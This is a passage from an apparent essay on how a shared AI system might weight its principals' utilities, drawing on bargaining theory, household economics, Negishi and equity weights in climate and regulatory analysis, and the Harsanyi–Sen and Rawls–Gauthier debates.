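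Duffie's third challenge is the practical one of distinguishing these bets from useful trades such as hedging, which enforcers must do. If Small asks for more computing time in the event of a drought, it may be insuring its farmers or betting that Large has underestimated the chance of one, and it could easily be doing both.

*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* turns the objection into a theorem. It imposes three conditions on a regulator:

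- The regulator allows any trade between people with identical beliefs.
- If it allows several unrelated trades, each between people with identical beliefs, it also allows them all together.
- If it allows two unrelated trades together, it allows either one alone.

Only a policy of allowing everything meets all three conditions, so anyone who wants to forbid the cake bet has to reject at least one of them.

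A guarantee set too high can also lead the parties to build the separate systems that Critch hoped to prevent. Suppose Alice and Bob would each expect 22 from a robot of their own. They would accept a guarantee of 10, or anything up to about 14, but would refuse an even split. A designer can still offer the loser quite a lot within this limit.

The charge of paternalism is strongest when the people who bet also bear the loss. It is weaker when officials agree to a bet for a whole state, because many of the people who would lose may never have shared the officials' confidence.

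### When the loser can leave

So far we have assumed that the losing party has to stay. After seeing a red cake, Bob expects nothing more from the robot, so he will leave if he has a better option.

Economists have studied this problem in insurance between people who can't commit to staying in the arrangement. *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) considers two people with fluctuating incomes who support each other, though either can leave at any time. In an efficient arrangement, their relative weights stay constant until one of them would do better by leaving. That person's weight then rises just enough to make staying as good as leaving. *Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 2019) generalizes the method, increasing a party's weight whenever the arrangement must give it more to keep it from leaving.

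Suppose Bob could leave after a red cake and get 10 elsewhere. With equal starting weights, the weights after a red cake are 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. To keep him, the robot must raise his weight from 0.1 to 0.45, half of Alice's. At that ratio, giving Alice the whole cake and splitting it are equally good, and a fair coin toss between them gives Bob exactly 10. If Alice can also leave and get 10 elsewhere after a green cake, the result is the same as with a guarantee of 10.

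The agent can raise a weight that has fallen to zero by adding to it, as happened in the FrozenLake experiment, but it will do this only for a principal with a credible alternative.

Exit therefore protects the party with the better alternative, which is often the stronger party. In the triangle example, Large gives the signal a 20 percent chance of appearing and Small gives it 80 percent. Small gets the computing job if the signal appears, and Large gets it otherwise. If Large can leave after seeing the signal and build its own system, worth 3.5, the shared system must replace (0, 6) with (3.5, 4.25) to keep Large when it does appear. Large's expectation rises from 9.6 to 10.3, and Small's falls from 4.8 to 3.4. If the signal doesn't appear, Small still gets nothing, because it has no outside alternative. Small's negotiators could ask for something Small can take if it leaves, such as a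 copy of the system or ownership of some of the computers.

### Lying about beliefs and alternatives

All these calculations assume the principals are honest. Alice can gain at Bob's expense by pretending to think red and green are equally likely, and Bob can do the same to her. If both tell this lie, the robot always splits the cake and each gets 20.

Suppose each principal must choose between the truth and this one lie. Lying is better whatever the other does, since an honest principal who faces a liar expects only 18. If both lie, they get the even split that the outsider would have chosen. If only one lies, the honest one suffers even by the outsider's beliefs, under which the liar can expect 25 and the honest principal 10.

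Alice gained by hiding her confidence, but under other rules people gain by exaggerating theirs. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) studies people who all want to increase their group's wealth but disagree about which investment will pay. The group averages the probabilities they report and invests accordingly. In a two-person example, if one person thinks an event is 40 percent likely and the other 70 percent, they report 0 and 100 percent, and the group acts on 50. If their true beliefs are 60 and 80 percent, they report 20 and 100, and the group acts on 60. Designers therefore can't correct for lying by assuming that people always hide their confidence or always exaggerate it.

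Chambers and colleagues also report a theorem by Eric Bahel and Yves Sprumont about rules that use both beliefs and tastes. If the rule respects unanimity and nobody can ever gain by lying, then in each state of the world one person must get their way. The cake bet has this form, because Alice gets her favorite outcome after red and Bob gets his after green. If the contract fixed that plan without asking for beliefs, neither could gain by misreporting them, but the loser would still get nothing.

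Critch points out that principals can also lie about their outside options. If Large has no alternative to a deal but convinces Small that it has one worth 3.5, the Nash solution in the triangle moves from (6, 3) to (7.75, 2.125). A fixed guarantee doesn't depend on anyone's reported beliefs or alternatives, although Bob could still exaggerate how much cake he needs to reach a utility of 10.

### Products and side payments

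*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* suggests having a negotiable agent maximize the product of its principals' gains over a baseline instead of the sum of their utilities. The principals could also pay each other.

In the post's example, Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens, each worth a cent to Alice and $10 million to Bob. Without payments, the Nash solution gives each of them 50 tokens, so Alice ends up with 50 cents and Bob with $500 million. With payments, Bob can take all the tokens and give Alice half the money. One commenter objected that an equal split gives no weight to Bob's ability to get more for a token. The author replied that Bob had this ability by luck in the example, and that if he had paid to acquire it, he should recover his costs before they split the rest.

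The post only sketches how this would work in a negotiable agent, and the effect on a weak party depends on when the agent multiplies the parties' gains. If both baselines in the cake example are zero and the robot maximizes the product of what Alice and Bob expect from the whole plan, it chooses the same bet as before, because no plan has a larger product than 27 × 27.

The agent could instead wait until it sees the color and then use the updated weights as exponents. If the cake is red, it maximizes *x*⁰·⁹ × *y*⁰·¹, which gives Alice 27 and Bob 6. Bob's starting weight now matters too, because raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 increases his utility after red from 6 to about 18.5. But with equal starting weights, each principal expects only 24.9 from this rule under their own beliefs, so both would still prefer the original bet.

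Side payments can do better. Suppose Alice and Bob also have money, and a dollar is worth one unit of utility to each. The robot could always split the cake while they bet $10 on its color. The winner would end up with 30 and the loser with 10. Each would expect 28 and prefer this to the original bet, while the outsider would value it at 20 each. Guaranteeing the loser something no longer lowers either principal's expected utility by their own beliefs, because they can bet without wasting cake.

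But they would want to raise the stakes. A $20 bet gives the winner $40 and the loser $0, and each side expects $36. A limit on stakes would protect the loser but would again forbid a bet that both want. The method also requires both sides to have something to stake, and a poor state may have little except its influence over the shared system.

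## Weights that record power: households and climate models

A married couple shares one budget much as Large and Small share one AI system. Economists used to treat such a couple as a single consumer with one utility function, in what is called the unitary model. Pollak explains that this model predicts income pooling, meaning that a couple's spending depends on their total income from sources other than work, not on which of them receives it.

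The collective model, which the economist Pierre-André Chiappori developed from the late 1980s, gives each spouse a separate utility function. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, assume only that the couple's choices are efficient, however they reach them. The couple then act as if they were maximizing

*μ* × (wife's utility) + (1 − *μ*) × (husband's utility)

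where *μ* is the wife's weight. It can change with prices, with each spouse's income and with anything else that affects how they would fare without a deal.

Suppose a couple has £200 a week for personal spending, and each spouse's utility is the logarithm of what they spend on themselves. The weighted sum of their utilities is highest when each spouse's share of the money equals their weight. If the wife's weight, *μ*, is 0.4, she spends £80 and her husband spends £120. If a new divorce law improves her alternative to the marriage and raises *μ* to 0.45, she spends £90 although the couple is no richer, which the unitary model can't explain.

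Economists call a variable like the divorce law a distribution factor, because it affects the weights without changing the couple's preferences or joint budget. In *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors*, Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori (2006) study how researchers can test the collective model and what they can infer from it. One test relies on the model's assumption that every distribution factor affects spending only through the single number *μ*. If the divorce law and a £10 shift of income from husband to wife each raise spending on her clothes by £2, they should also have equal effects on spending on food, tobacco and everything else.

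Browning and Chiappori ran a different test on surveys of household spending in Canada. In the standard theory of a single consumer, the price of tea affects the demand for coffee exactly as much as the price of coffee affects the demand for tea, once we compensate the consumer for the price changes. Couples can violate this symmetry because a price change may also shift *μ*, but only in a limited way, since there is just one weight to shift. The Canadian couples violated symmetry and didn't pool their incomes, while people living alone satisfied symmetry. Browning and Chiappori could not reject any of the collective model's restrictions.

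Efficiency is still an assumption, and some households don't satisfy it. Christopher Udry found in 1994 that families in Burkina Faso farmed women's plots less intensively than otherwise similar men's plots. The families could probably have grown more by spreading the same labor and fertilizer more evenly. If so, no positive weights on the members' utilities can account for their choices.

### From fathers' pay to mothers' purses

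Income pooling is hard to test because a spouse's income partly depends on the couple's decisions. A wife who works longer hours earns more and may need more clothes for work, even if her bargaining weight hasn't changed.

In *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997) avoided this problem by studying a change in British policy. Parents used to get much of the state's support for children through a tax allowance, which usually raised the father's take-home pay. In the late 1970s the government replaced it with child benefit, a cash payment that normally went to the mother. From April 1979 the benefit was £4 a week for each child. Mothers had previously received only a smaller allowance, which excluded the first child.

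Lundberg and colleagues compared household spending before and after a change in which parent got the money, and found that families had shifted their spending toward goods for women and children. If couples pooled their incomes, the change shouldn't have mattered.

Such a comparison can also pick up other changes from the same period, such as a change in fashion. Julie Hotchkiss raised this problem in 2005, after finding that spending on women's clothing had also risen relative to men's among couples without children, who didn't receive the benefit. Later research with data on individual households supported the original conclusion. It covered a wide range of goods and found that mothers and children had gained at fathers' expense, with no similar shift among childless couples.

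The evidence against income pooling is therefore fairly good, but it doesn't show that the reform changed *μ* permanently. Couples who marry after such a reform know who will get the benefit, so they can agree that the husband will hand over less of his own pay.

It is also hard to say which kinds of income give a spouse power. Pollak argues that wage rates matter more than earnings. A wife who earns a lot only because she works long hours wouldn't necessarily be better off after a divorce than one who works less for the same hourly wage. A wife with a high wage would be better off, even if she currently works very little.

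A weight in this model describes how a couple behaves but doesn't justify that behavior. If a wife's weight is 0.4 because a divorce would leave her poor, that weight is no reason for a judge to award her 40 percent of the couple's property. Officials who pay a benefit to mothers in order to raise *μ* need a separate reason, such as evidence that the money is more likely to reach the children.

### Negishi's theorem

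In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi proved that we can also describe a competitive market as maximizing a weighted sum of people's utilities. In a competitive equilibrium, everybody takes prices as given and buys the best goods they can afford, and supply equals demand. A person's last dollar brings the same extra utility whichever good they spend it on. Economists call this extra utility the person's marginal utility of income.

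When each person's weight is one divided by their marginal utility of income, an extra dollar's worth of any good adds 1 to the weighted sum, whoever receives it. If people get less utility from each additional dollar, moving goods from one person to another can't raise the sum, so the market outcome maximizes it.

In *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, Stanton (2010) describes how economists use this result to compute an equilibrium. They guess the weights and find the outcome that maximizes the weighted sum. They then check how far each person is over or under budget, adjust the weights and repeat until everyone's budget balances. The weights therefore depend on what people owned at the start.

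Suppose the world has two regions with equal populations. People in North consume $50,000 a year each, people in South consume $5,000, and everyone's utility is the logarithm of their consumption. The utility gained from an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to consumption, so it is ten times as large in South as in North. The Negishi weights are therefore 10:1 in North's favor. A planner who could freely divide the combined $55,000 would keep the existing division under these weights, but would choose $27,500 each under equal weights.

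Now suppose the regions can't send each other money, and North could cut its emissions at a cost of $100 to each of its people, which would spare each person in South $50 of climate damage.

| Weights on utility (North:South) | Value of an extra dollar (North:South) | Effect of the cut on the weighted sum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 (Negishi) | 1:1 | −0.0200 + 0.0100 | reject |
| 1:1 | 1:10 | −0.0020 + 0.0100 | accept |

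With Negishi weights, a planner in effect adds up dollars, so $50 counts for less than $100. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also adds up dollars and gives the same result, so an analyst who never mentions weights is using roughly Negishi weights.

### The RICE model

Climate economists use integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the economy with a model of the climate, to calculate how much to cut emissions. William Nordhaus and Zili Yang published one of the best known, RICE, in 1996. It divides the world into regions and maximizes a weighted sum of their welfare over time.

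Equal weights cause a problem in such a model because the weighted sum rises whenever income moves from a rich region to a poor one. Stanton quotes Yang and Nordhaus on a version of RICE that had no ordinary channel for moving capital between regions. Capital from the richest region flowed in large amounts through a small channel meant for technology transfers.

Modelers use Negishi weights to prevent this. As Stanton describes it, they first run the model with no trade or transfers between regions. They then set each region's weight in each period to one divided by its marginal utility of consumption, and run the model again with those weights. A dollar now counts equally everywhere, so transfers bring no improvement and the best plan cuts emissions wherever cutting is cheapest. The plan therefore puts the same price on carbon in every region.

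The weights in RICE change from one period to the next, whereas Negishi's were constant. In *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, Lang (2025) reports other economists' objection that the changing weights distort how much the regions save. If the weights add up to 1 in each period, a region whose share of world consumption is growing gets a rising weight. The model then treats that region's people as more patient than they are. The resulting plan lacks Pareto-optimality, the one property that Negishi's theorem guarantees under ideal conditions.

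### A simulation or a recommendation

Stanton objects that Negishi weights freeze the existing distribution of income and treat human welfare as more valuable in richer regions. The models also treat differences in income inconsistently. They count an extra dollar for less in the future because people will be richer, which weakens the case for expensive emission cuts now, but the weights cancel this effect when the models compare regions in the same year. Stanton adds that most users of the results probably don't know about the weights, since modelers tend to describe them in technical terms such as "equalizing the shadow price of capital".

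The modelers defend their approach in several ways. Some whom Stanton quotes concede that large flows of capital to poor regions would greatly improve welfare, but argue that without the weights "the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment" would obscure climate change. Nordhaus has also said that the calculation simulates markets. Lang reports that Nordhaus wrote that if the distribution of resources is ethically unacceptable, the maximization is "purely algorithmic" and has no compelling ethical force. Nordhaus and Paul Sztorc likewise said that they don't view the solution as a world central planner's plan.

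This last defense works for a forecast of what markets would do, but not for advice that governments adopt the resulting carbon price. The same 10:1 weights summarize who owns what in the forecast, but in the advice they mean that North's welfare should count ten times as much.

The defense based on political realism has a different weakness. If rich countries won't make large transfers, modelers can exclude transfers from the feasible set and choose the weights separately, as Lang recommends. The table follows this approach. The two regions can't send each other money in either row, and the planner with equal weights still accepts the emission cut. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on Stanton's article, also argues that good policies would weight everyone's utility equally even if redistribution were impossible.

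Other economists defend the weights by arguing that climate policy should aim for efficiency and that governments can deal with inequality through transfers. Lang replies that the efficient amount of emission cuts depends on who has the money, because richer people will pay more to avoid climate damage. Transfers would therefore change the efficient policy, and the inequality remains if they don't happen.

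Lang reran a modified version of RICE with everyone's welfare weighted equally and no transfers allowed. A single worldwide carbon price was about 15 percent higher in 2025 than with Negishi weights. When the price could differ between regions, it was higher in rich countries and lower in poor ones, and cumulative global emissions were 21 percent lower. Much of the increase in the single price comes from Africa, the region with the highest damages and the fastest population growth. The best carbon price for Africa is more than twice the best price for the United States.

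However, equal weights don't always lead to stricter policy. Lang proves that they raise the single carbon price only if poorer countries want a higher price than richer ones. If poor countries suffered little from climate change and paid heavily for cutting emissions, equal weights would lower the price. Lang compares the Negishi solution to "one dollar, one vote" and the equal-weight solution roughly to "one person, one vote".

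The same move from description to recommendation could happen with Large and Small. Suppose an auditor infers weights of 10:1 from how they have divided computing time so far. These weights may accurately record their bargaining power. But if engineers then program the shared system to maximize the weighted sum of their utilities, Large's past power becomes part of the system's goal. If Small later built a good system of its own, its position in any new bargain would improve, but its weight in the shared system would stay the same.

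Researchers have also inferred weights from treaties. *International Climate Policy and Regional Welfare Weights* (2010) looks for weights consistent with how the 1997 Kyoto Protocol shared the burden of cutting emissions, and finds that the treaty favored the EU. A later EU proposal favored developing countries if we ignore income differences, but was "not at all generous" to them if we account for those differences. The two-region example shows how both can be true. A treaty that values a dollar in South at twice a dollar in North looks generous to South, but equal concern for welfare would value it at ten times a dollar in North. The treaty therefore gives South's utility only a fifth of the weight it gives North's.

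### Equity weights and the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage, in money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Some analysts adjust it with equity weights, also called distributional weights, which count a dollar of damage more heavily if it falls on poorer people. These weights apply to money rather than utility. In the earlier example, a planner who values everyone's utility equally would put an equity weight of 10 on South's dollars, so that weight gives South no special favor.

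Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) calculated the effect of a weighting method that US guidelines had adopted in 2023. A group's weight is the ratio of the US median income to the group's median income, raised to the power *η*. The exponent *η* measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, and a value of 1 corresponds to the logarithms used above. The guidelines suggested 1.4, so a group with half the US median income gets a weight of about 2.6, and one with a third gets about 4.7.

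With these weights, the social cost of carbon rises nearly eightfold. The US Environmental Protection Agency's unweighted estimate was $190 a tonne. The weighted estimate is about $400 if we discount future people's welfare by 1.5 percent a year, and more than $1,300 if we discount it by 0.1 percent. The increase is large because the US median income is above the 90th percentile of world incomes, so most of the people climate change will harm get a weight above 1.

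The size of the increase depends heavily on *η*. Values between 1 and 1.5 multiply the social cost of carbon by roughly 4 to 10, and a value of 2 multiplies it by more than 25. The weighted figures are in dollars as valued by an American with the median income. If the reference were a poorer country, every weight would shrink in proportion, and the weighted estimate could fall below the unweighted one. Prest and colleagues explain that this choice is like a choice of units and can't change the verdict on a policy if analysts weight the policy's costs the same way. So it would be a mistake to compare a weighted $1,300 of damage with the unweighted cost that a regulation imposes on poor Americans.

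The larger ethical decision may be whether to count foreigners at all. Giving them no weight, rather than the same weight as Americans, can change the estimate by a factor of ten.

### Official guidance

The US method appeared in the November 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis. It permitted agencies to use income weights but didn't require them. *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025) reports that the first analysis using these weights appeared in the government's official journal in 2024. The paper's author helped with that analysis at the Food and Drug Administration.

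On 31 January 2025 President Trump's order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) told the budget office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which the office did in February (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, 2025). In May, Clark (2025), the official in charge of regulatory review, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that they would need to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Where the law requires agencies to consider emissions, the guidance told them to count only effects within the United States, unless the law also requires them to consider effects abroad. Clark justified avoiding money values on the grounds that the estimates are too uncertain, but the restriction to domestic effects is a choice about whose welfare counts. It gives people abroad a weight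 of zero, whereas the 2023 method would have given most of them a weight above 1.

The UK still allows distributional weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's guide to appraising public spending, uses the same formula with the UK median income and an exponent of 1.3. A pound that goes to a household with half the median income counts as about £2.46, and a pound that goes to one with twice the median counts as about 41 pence. Dunton (2026), in *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance*, reports that the new edition is also intended to balance investment more evenly across regions, after concerns that earlier guidance had favored London and the South East.

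To apply the weights, analysts need to know who ends up with the benefits. A new rail line in a poor district may save its residents time, but if rents then rise, their landlords take part of the gain. *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal*, published by the Department for Transport in May 2026, considers how benefits pass from one market to another in this way.

HM Treasury requires analysts to present weighted estimates next to unweighted ones. Stanton similarly suggested running each climate model with and without Negishi weights, which would let ministers see how much the recommended policy depends on the weights.

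## Does choosing protective weights mean choosing a moral theory?

HM Treasury has a published reason for counting a poor household's pound as more than a pound: poorer people get more out of it. Whoever drafts the terms of the system that Large and Small will share, and gives Small more than it could win for itself, owes Large a reason too. One argument holds that any such reason commits the drafter to a moral theory:

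1. Every efficient outcome the drafter could aim for has supporting weights.
2. The states' bargaining power already fixes one set of weights, which belongs to the deal they would strike on their own.
3. To depart from those weights in order to protect Small, the drafter needs a reason other than power.
4. Such a reason is moral, and to act on it is to adopt a moral theory.

Premise 1 is true whenever lotteries make the feasible set convex, but it establishes very little, because we can't tell from the weights why anyone chose the outcome.

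Premise 2 fails on a flat edge. If Large can get 3.5 without a deal, the Nash solution in the triangle is (7.75, 2.125), with weights of 1:2. A drafter who insists on (4, 4) nearly doubles Small's utility without changing the weights. The argument works better if it is about departing from the *outcome* that power would produce. Even then, bargaining theories predict different outcomes. In the quarter-disc, with the same disagreement point, the Nash solution is (8, 6) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about (7.82, 6.23). A drafter could move from the first to the second, help Small a little, and claim only to have corrected a prediction of what power would produce.

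Premise 3 is true of only some people. It doesn't fit Small's ambassador, who wants more for Small because Small would benefit, and needs no other reason. If the ambassador wins better terms by threatening to walk out, those terms still reflect bargaining power. The premise does fit an arbitrator, an engineer with no stake in the result, or a government of Large that gives up something it could have kept.

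The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which claims that reasons other than power are moral and that accepting a moral reason means accepting a whole moral theory. Either claim might be false, because the reasons could be prudential, and someone could accept a moral reason without accepting a whole theory. An older doubt is whether a weighted sum of utilities has anything to do with morality.

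### Does the sum add up welfare?

Harsanyi believed that two theorems gave utilitarianism a new foundation. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, distinguishes the aggregation theorem from the impartial observer theorem. The second concerns someone who imagines being in each person's position, with that person's tastes and circumstances. Harsanyi assumed that the observer had an equal chance of being in each position, and concluded that the observer would rank societies by their average utility.

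Sen accepted the mathematics of the aggregation theorem but not its utilitarian interpretation, calling it "primarily a representation theorem". According to *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015), his main complaint was that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities only summarize how people choose between gambles. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham wanted to add up welfare, and the theorem does not show that these utilities are the same as welfare.

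The interviewer found that Small's officials would swap certain night access for a 60 percent chance of full access, but not for a lower one. Harsanyi would say that night access therefore brings them 60 percent of the benefit of full access. In his replies to Sen, he argued that the risks people will take for something show how important it is to them. Sen could answer that night access may bring only half the benefit, and that the officials demand a 60 percent chance because they dislike risk.

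Who is right affects whether an observer who adds utilities counts as a utilitarian. Suppose each state's utility is the square root of its welfare. One policy gives Large a welfare of 81 and Small nothing, and another gives each of them 25. The utilities are then (9, 0) and (5, 5). The observer prefers the second policy, by 10 to 9. A classical utilitarian, who adds welfare, prefers the first, by 81 to 50. The observer is therefore a prioritarian about welfare.

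Weymark also argued that even adding up utilities is a convention. If we replace each state's utility with its cube, the new numbers represent the same preferences, and the same observer now adds up their cube roots. Economists prefer the version without cube roots because it lets them calculate with expected values, which is convenient but has no moral significance.

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer both objections by following a hint from Sen. They introduce a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up welfare. They don't assume that utility measures welfare, only that each party's utility and welfare rank riskless outcomes in the same order. They then suppose that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries while meeting the two conditions Harsanyi imposed on every observer, expected utility theory and Pareto Indifference.

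With square roots, no such extension exists. The utilitarian is indifferent between welfare levels of (100, 0), (0, 100) and (50, 50), since each adds up to 100. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must follow a weighted sum of the states' utilities, which are (10, 0), (0, 10) and about (7.07, 7.07). Indifference between the first two outcomes requires equal weights. But with both weights set to 1, (50, 50) scores about 14.1 and the other two score 10, so the utilitarian would have to prefer (50, 50). The contradiction disappears only if welfare is linear in utility.

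Fleurbaey and Mongin prove this in general, given some continuity and enough variety in the outcomes. So any observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions, utilitarian or not, ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of the same welfare numbers that the classical utilitarian adds. The weights may be unequal, which they admit is a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

A utilitarian could still resist this argument by adding welfare and maximizing its expected total, whatever the parties think about risk. Suppose both states can have a welfare of 36 for certain, or toss a coin that gives both of them 100 or both of them nothing. Each prefers the certain 36, which is worth 6 units of utility, to the toss, which is worth an expected 5. This utilitarian overrules them both and prefers the toss, because its expected welfare is 50 each. Fleurbaey and Mongin take objections to the Pareto principle and to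 expected utility seriously, but they point out that a critic who relies on those objections is no longer claiming that the theorem is irrelevant to utilitarianism.

Sen's complaint assumes that "well-being" already refers to a precise quantity, so that we can ask whether utility measures it. Greaves (2016) questions this assumption in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*. Greaves argues that the word is, or at least was, indeterminate between several quantities, and that Harsanyi therefore went as far toward defending the original utilitarianism as anyone could coherently ask. The square-root example illustrates the difficulty, because it stipulated welfare levels of 81 and 25 without explaining what would make them correct. A critic who uses such examples has to supply an explanation that doesn't come from choices under risk.

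Rejecting expected utility may not be enough to escape Harsanyi's argument either. In 2020 David McCarthy, Kalle Mikkola and Teruji Thomas proved similar theorems that are consistent with rejecting all of the expected utility axioms.

None of this settles the argument about Small, because a drafter who selects one outcome for one decision hasn't accepted Harsanyi's conditions for anything else. That choice therefore doesn't make the drafter even a weighted utilitarian.

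### Several theories, one outcome

Suppose the drafter chooses (6, 3) in the triangle, on the grounds that less would be unfair to Small. Several principles allow this choice, all with supporting weights of 1:2. They come apart if the next job has the feasible set *x* + 4*y* ≤ 40, where Large could get up to 40 and Small up to 10:

| Principle | *x* + 2*y* ≤ 12 | *x* + 4*y* ≤ 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights of 1:2 | (6, 3), tied with the rest of the edge | (40, 0) |
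| Maximize *x* + *y*, with a floor of 3 for Small | (6, 3) | (28, 3) |
| Maximize log *x* + log *y* | (6, 3) | (20, 5) |

The drafter may hold none of these principles. People can be sure that it is wrong to leave Small with nothing, yet have no settled view about how much Large should give up to prevent it. The conviction about Small is a moral judgment, but it is much less than a general moral theory.

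Groups often act on such judgments. In 1995, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements," in which judges or legislators agree on a result but disagree about the theory that would justify it. Large's officials might accept a floor of 3 because they are concerned for the poor, and Small's because they think sovereign states deserve equal respect. These reasons don't contradict each other on any matter of fact, unlike Alice and Bob's reasons for their bet.

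A shared AI system needs instructions for jobs that nobody has seen yet, which makes it harder for the drafter to stop at a single judgment. A written rule settles all of those jobs, much as a moral theory would. A drafter who chose weights of 1:2 to protect Small would be dismayed if the rule led to (40, 0), which gives Small nothing.

But a rule in a treaty can have limits that a moral theory can't. The states could adopt the floor for five years, exclude military decisions from it, and replace it if it proved too burdensome, all without believing that it determines what is right. The more decisions the rule covers, and the harder it is to amend, the closer the drafter comes to choosing a moral theory in practice.

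### Prudent reasons to protect the weak

Large could also protect Small out of self-interest. Suppose its officials think there is a probability *p* that the two states will trade places while the system is running, and that Large would then value Small's share just as Small does now. The officials would want the point that maximizes (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, a weighted sum with the probabilities as weights.

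Such insurance gives Small little protection when *p* is low. If *p* is 10 percent, the best point on the arc of the quarter-disc is about (9.94, 1.10), which is much worse for Small than the (8, 6) it could win by bargaining. Large has a reason to offer Small more than 6 only if *p* is above three sevenths, or about 43 percent. At 50 percent, the weights are equal, as they are for Harsanyi's impartial observer, but that observer imagines an even chance of being in either position, whatever the real odds are. Choosing to reason from this imagined chance is a moral decision, and a forecast of the real odds cannot justify it.

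Stability is another prudent reason to give Small more. Suppose Small would disrupt the project if it got less than 6.5, and Large would lose 1 unit as a result. Giving Small 6.5 reduces Large's payoff by only about 0.4, so Large agrees. But in that case Small's better deal reflects power that was not included in the disagreement point.

Large might also want to impress others. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, a theory of how people make moral judgments, Levine, Chater and colleagues suggest that being generous to those who can't bargain for it may show those who can that one is a good partner. If these onlookers care only about how Large would treat *them*, everyone's reasons are prudential. But if they think it wrong to exploit Small, Large's prudential reason depends on their moral one.

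Suppose that Small can never gain any power. Insurance gives it a weight of zero, because *p* is zero. It can't disrupt anything, so stability gives Large no reason to concede. Reputation protects Small as long as outsiders care and can see what Large is doing. Small's lack of power doesn't affect a judgment that its people matter as much as Large's.

David Hume considered such a case in 1751. He imagined creatures who lived among us and could reason, but were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. Hume thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently but that justice would not apply to them. His example is a useful test even for people who disagree with him about justice. If Large's officials say that they would keep Small's weight even if Small were that weak, their reason isn't prudence. If they would drop it, premise 4 doesn't apply to them, and Small should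 ask for terms that are hard to change later.

### Is it neutral to leave power in place?

An official with authority over the terms makes a moral choice even by programming the system to deliver whatever the states would have agreed to on their own. Climate modelers make the same kind of choice when they use Negishi weights in policy advice. A mediator who can only carry messages between the two sides has no such choice to make.

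A long stretch of the quarter-disc's arc leaves neither state worse off than it would be with no deal, so feasibility alone doesn't determine which point the official should choose. To insist on (8, 6) within that range, the official has to explain why having a better alternative should entitle Large to a better outcome. One possible reason is respect for whatever the two states consent to, which is a moral reason.

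In 1955 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite tried to show how game theory could settle a question of fairness. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet in adjoining rooms, and each disturbs the other. Matthew would rather they both play at once than neither play, while Luke would rather neither play. Matthew therefore loses less if talks fail, and Braithwaite's solution lets him play on roughly three evenings in five.

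John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that dividing things according to people's "threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. He returned to the point later in *Justice as Fairness*, where he says that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time (quoted in Otsuka 2025, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*). Matthew's advantage comes from being able to stand the noise, which seems a poor reason to give him more evenings.

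Sen had criticized Nash's solution on similar grounds in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). When jobs are scarce, workers may agree to terrible wages because they would otherwise starve. Even if Nash's solution divides the gains from this agreement evenly between workers and employers, we could still say that the employers exploit the workers' weak position. Sen's objection applies to using the solution as an ethical standard, not to using it to predict wages.

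David Gauthier gave the most developed defense of the opposite view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which derives morality from what rational, self-interested people would agree to. For two parties, his bargaining rule gives the same result as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. But he restricted the disagreement point with a condition adapted from John Locke, under which a party may not improve its starting position by making others worse off than they would have been without it. Gauthier illustrated this with masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves will keep serving them voluntarily. Once free, the former slaves would have no reason to keep a bargain that only past coercion made attractive.

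If Large threatened to jam Small's system, Gauthier's condition would exclude the threat, as Diffractor's does, but leave unchanged the 3.5 that Large could get from its own chips and engineers. It therefore distinguishes advantages that come from harming others from all other advantages. Gauthier presented this as a requirement of rationality, but many readers have seen it as a moral view about which advantages people may keep.

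Harsanyi, who reviewed the book critically in 1987, had separated bargaining from morality in his own 1977 book. He assigned bargaining to game theory, in which each party pursues its own interests, and moral judgment to ethics, in which an observer gives everyone's interests equal consideration.

Brian Barry divided theories of justice in a similar way in 1989. In theories of mutual advantage, such as Gauthier's, people's reason to be just is that they benefit from cooperation, so the terms must reflect what each could get without it. In theories of impartiality, people want to be able to defend their conduct to others on terms that nobody could reasonably reject, and bargaining power plays no role. Mutual advantage has the strength of giving Large a reason to comply, but that reason lapses if Large no longer needs Small.

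Excluding power doesn't settle what should replace it. Rawls and Harsanyi both asked what people would choose if they didn't know which position they would occupy. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark explain in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* that Rawls thought of this as a negotiation between several people, though we can also treat it as a choice by one impartial observer. Harsanyi's observer maximizes average utility and, if the two states' utility units are comparable, gives Large the whole computing job, which yields utilities of (12, 0). Rawls gave priority to the worst-off group, whose position he measured by goods such as income, rights and opportunities rather than by utility. Applying the same rule to utilities gives (4, 4).

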